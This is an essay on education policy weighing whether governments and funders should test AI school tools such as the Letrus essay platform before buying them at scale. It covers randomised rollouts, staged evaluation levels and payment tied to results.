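AI tools are developing faster than researchers can evaluate them, according to *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Bellwether (2025), an American education non-profit, notes that developers update AI tools much more often than they updated earlier school software. With Letrus, for example, more than three years passed between the trial's registration and the statewide programme, and a state that buys the platform today reportedly gets a newer kind of software than the version tested in the trial.

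Trials need not take that long, however. Google's trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone lasted eight weeks, and Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) promises brief reports as the company's trials proceed, with a fuller account to follow. A trial's result also depends on more than the software. In 2019 students wrote five essays in lesson time, with their own teacher, for an exam that has barely changed since, so evidence about that arrangement should outlast any one version of the program. Rapid change is also a problem for buyers, because a state that signs a three-year contract cannot know what its students will be using in the third year.

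The more emotive argument is that waiting costs students something. A student has only one final year, and Espírito Santo has about 28,000 such students at a time. Whether a year's delay is worth it depends on what the test might prevent. Suppose a tool is equally likely to raise essay scores by 15 points or lower them by 5, and that a one-year test in half the schools would reveal which. The table adds up the expected average gain of each year's students:

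| Plan | First year | Each later year | Total over two years | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy for every school and keep it | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Test in half the schools, then buy only if it helps | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 32.5 |

Under these assumptions, testing first is better if the state would otherwise keep the tool for more than two years. Early students are worse off, but there is a 50% chance that testing spares later students a harmful tool. If the bad outcome were no effect instead of a loss, buying at once would always be better, by 3.75 points in total, before counting the price. The case for buying at once is therefore strong for tools that are free and harmless, and it weakens as the price or the chance of harm rises.

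Even if most of these tools are cheap, as supporters of speed might reply, students may give up ordinary practice to use them. Students with Letrus wrote roughly half as many essays outside the platform as control students did. If the software had been useless, they would have lost part of that practice, a loss not included in the licence fee.

### Arguments for testing first

Some AI tools have lowered students' results, as in the trials in Türkiye and Maryland. A buyer in a hurry could argue that the main danger is chatbots that hand out answers, which a school can avoid without waiting for its own trial. Avoiding them is a sensible first filter, but it would not necessarily have excluded the Maryland tutor, which drew on materials the instructors had chosen.

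A second concern is that a large purchase is hard to reverse, partly because a state that cancels may lose its exercises and student records. Buying for everyone also removes the control group, so the state can't easily tell if the tool stops working.

On 2 September 2026, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and its schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year pause on generative AI for students up to eighth grade, Lake reports. The pause covers nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the city's school system, and the city plans to spend the year studying the technology's effects. But pausing the tools for all these students, like buying them for everyone, leaves the city without a comparison group, so it will have to rely mostly on evidence from elsewhere. It could have learned more by letting some randomly chosen schools keep using the tools under supervision.

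The laptop programme is the critics' favourite precedent. Lake cites the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath, who told a US Senate committee that indiscriminate digital expansion had weakened learning. Test scores did fall among some students as schools brought in computers, but much else changed in those years, including the pandemic, so the trend alone does not show how much computers contributed. If officials had used a lottery to decide which districts got laptops first, comparing early and later districts would have given much clearer evidence of the laptops' effect.

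A lottery does little harm when there is not enough of something for everyone. Letrus was short of graders in 2019, so most schools would have gone without them however Sedu chose schools. Judging by Suzman's remark about scale, the foundation is in a similar position. If 500 schools want a tutoring tool and its grant covers 200, then 300 will go without the tool whether or not the foundation draws lots.

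If the foundation wants to reach the poorest schools first, it can hold the lottery among them. The small number of schools in each pilot might be a more serious problem. With ten schools using a tool and ten without it, a trial otherwise as precise as the one in Espírito Santo could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations (35 essay points) or more, twice the effect of Letrus. Many small pilots, each evaluated separately, could therefore be expensive and still provide little evidence.

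Funding should not be an obstacle to larger trials. The planned trial of Letrus in Ceará, which J-PAL confirms ended when USAID closed, had a grant of US$970,000. One per cent of the Gates Foundation's education money would pay for four such grants.

### Ways to test while buying

A state can begin buying the tool at once and still keep a control group if it draws lots to decide which schools get it first. Half the schools might start this year and the other half next year, and researchers would compare the two groups at the end of the first year. Final-year students in the second group leave school before the tool arrives, so researchers can keep comparing them with final-year students from the first group at university and at work. For younger students, the comparison would last only until the second group got the tool.

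Espírito Santo could have tested Letrus in the 98 schools outside the trial when it extended the tool to them. If these schools resembled those in the trial, a lottery that split them into two groups of 49 could have detected an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, close to the original result. The estimate would probably have been less precise, because the excluded schools were smaller. Even so, the test would have given the state its first real evidence about rural and poorly connected schools.

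Another approach is to run quick tests on every version of a tool and save large trials for those that pass. The Agency Fund, a funder of development projects, proposes four levels of evaluation in guidance that J-PAL has republished. The last column applies them to an essay tool:

| Level | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model | Are its answers accurate and suitable? | Compare its marks with those of expert graders |
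| 2. The product | Do people use it? | Send reminders to half the students and count who reads the comments |
| 3. The user | Does it change how people think or act? | Check whether students rework their arguments or only add connectives |
| 4. The impact | Does it improve the outcome that matters? | Assign schools by lot and compare ENEM scores |

For the first level, the guidance describes a telephone helpline for pregnant women. Experts write ideal answers to typical questions, then score the AI's answers out of five for relevance, empathy and completeness. In one example, a caller says her mother-in-law is angry with her, and the AI replies that the matter does not appear medical. That reply scores 4, 3 and 3, or 67% overall. Developers then adjust the AI's instructions and test again. They also have to repeat each test, because the same model can answer the same question differently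 and its supplier may change it without much notice.

The Agency Fund advises funders to see results from the first level before asking for an impact trial, since a tool that is unreliable or that nobody opens is unlikely to improve anything. This advice is a partial defence of the Gates Foundation, because requiring a trial as large as the one in Espírito Santo before spending anything would mean testing many products that were not ready.

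However, quick tests are much better at ruling out bad tools than at confirming good ones. The Turkish students with a standard chatbot got better marks in practice, so an early test would have favoured the version that later lowered their exam results. It would be reasonable to repeat the first three levels with every update and the fourth after a major change, such as Letrus's move from stock comments to a language model.

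J-PAL gives governments similar advice: start from a specific problem, test the tool in its own setting and keep teachers at the centre. On human oversight, J-PAL writes that adding trained graders to review the AI's feedback in Brazil did not improve results, but the graders in the trial marked the essays instead of reviewing the feedback. The trial therefore gives no evidence on whether people should check an AI's comments before students read them. That question is more pressing now that a language model may write new comments for every essay.

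Finally, a state can tie payment to results. It might pay a basic fee and add a bonus if scores in schools with the tool beat those in comparison schools by at least 0.05 standard deviations. The comparison schools are essential, since otherwise the company would earn its bonus whenever the exam was easy. So is the number of schools:

| | Chance of a bonus if the tool does nothing | Chance of a bonus if the true effect is 0.09 SD |
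|---|---|---|
| Trial as precise as the one in 2019 | About 5% | About 91% |
| Ten schools with the tool and ten without | About 25% | About 71% |

In a small pilot, much of the payment would depend on luck. The company would also have a reason to drill students in whatever the test measured, so outsiders would need to set and mark it, as they did for ENEM. A simpler contract would pay for each student who submits essays. That would not reward learning, but a state where half the students never used the platform would pay for only half the licences.

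### What would settle the dispute

The dispute over the Gates Foundation is mostly about facts that the foundation could publish: which tools it funds, how much of each grant goes to development, testing and expansion, and whether later payments depend on a trial's result. If the trials were publicly registered, as the Letrus trial was, outsiders could see each trial's main outcome measure before anyone knew the results.

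In December 2025 the foundation and ADQ, a sovereign investor from Abu Dhabi, had already announced funding for AI in African schools, including a new fund to take proven products to national scale. Wamda (2025), which carried the announcement, reported that over 93% of education technology products in low- and middle-income countries lack proof that they improve learning. If the fund supports only products with that proof, it will have fewer than 7% to choose from. If its grants go mainly to products without it, Vota's criticism will be hard to answer.

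The foundation's targets for 2030 will not settle the dispute. For example, it wants about 80% of students to pass first-year college courses that use software it supports. Pass rates can also rise because colleges grade more generously or enrol stronger students, so reaching 80% would not show that the software had helped.

The wider disagreement about speed depends on how much a tool's effect changes between versions, which hardly anyone has measured. A new trial of Letrus's current platform would help. If the gain were again around 16 points, governments could rely more on evidence about older versions, and the complaint that trials go out of date would be much weaker. If the gain had disappeared or doubled, they would need a new trial after each major change.

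It would also help to know how much a mistake would cost. Sedu could partly answer this without research by publishing what it pays Letrus per student and what it would owe if it cancelled.
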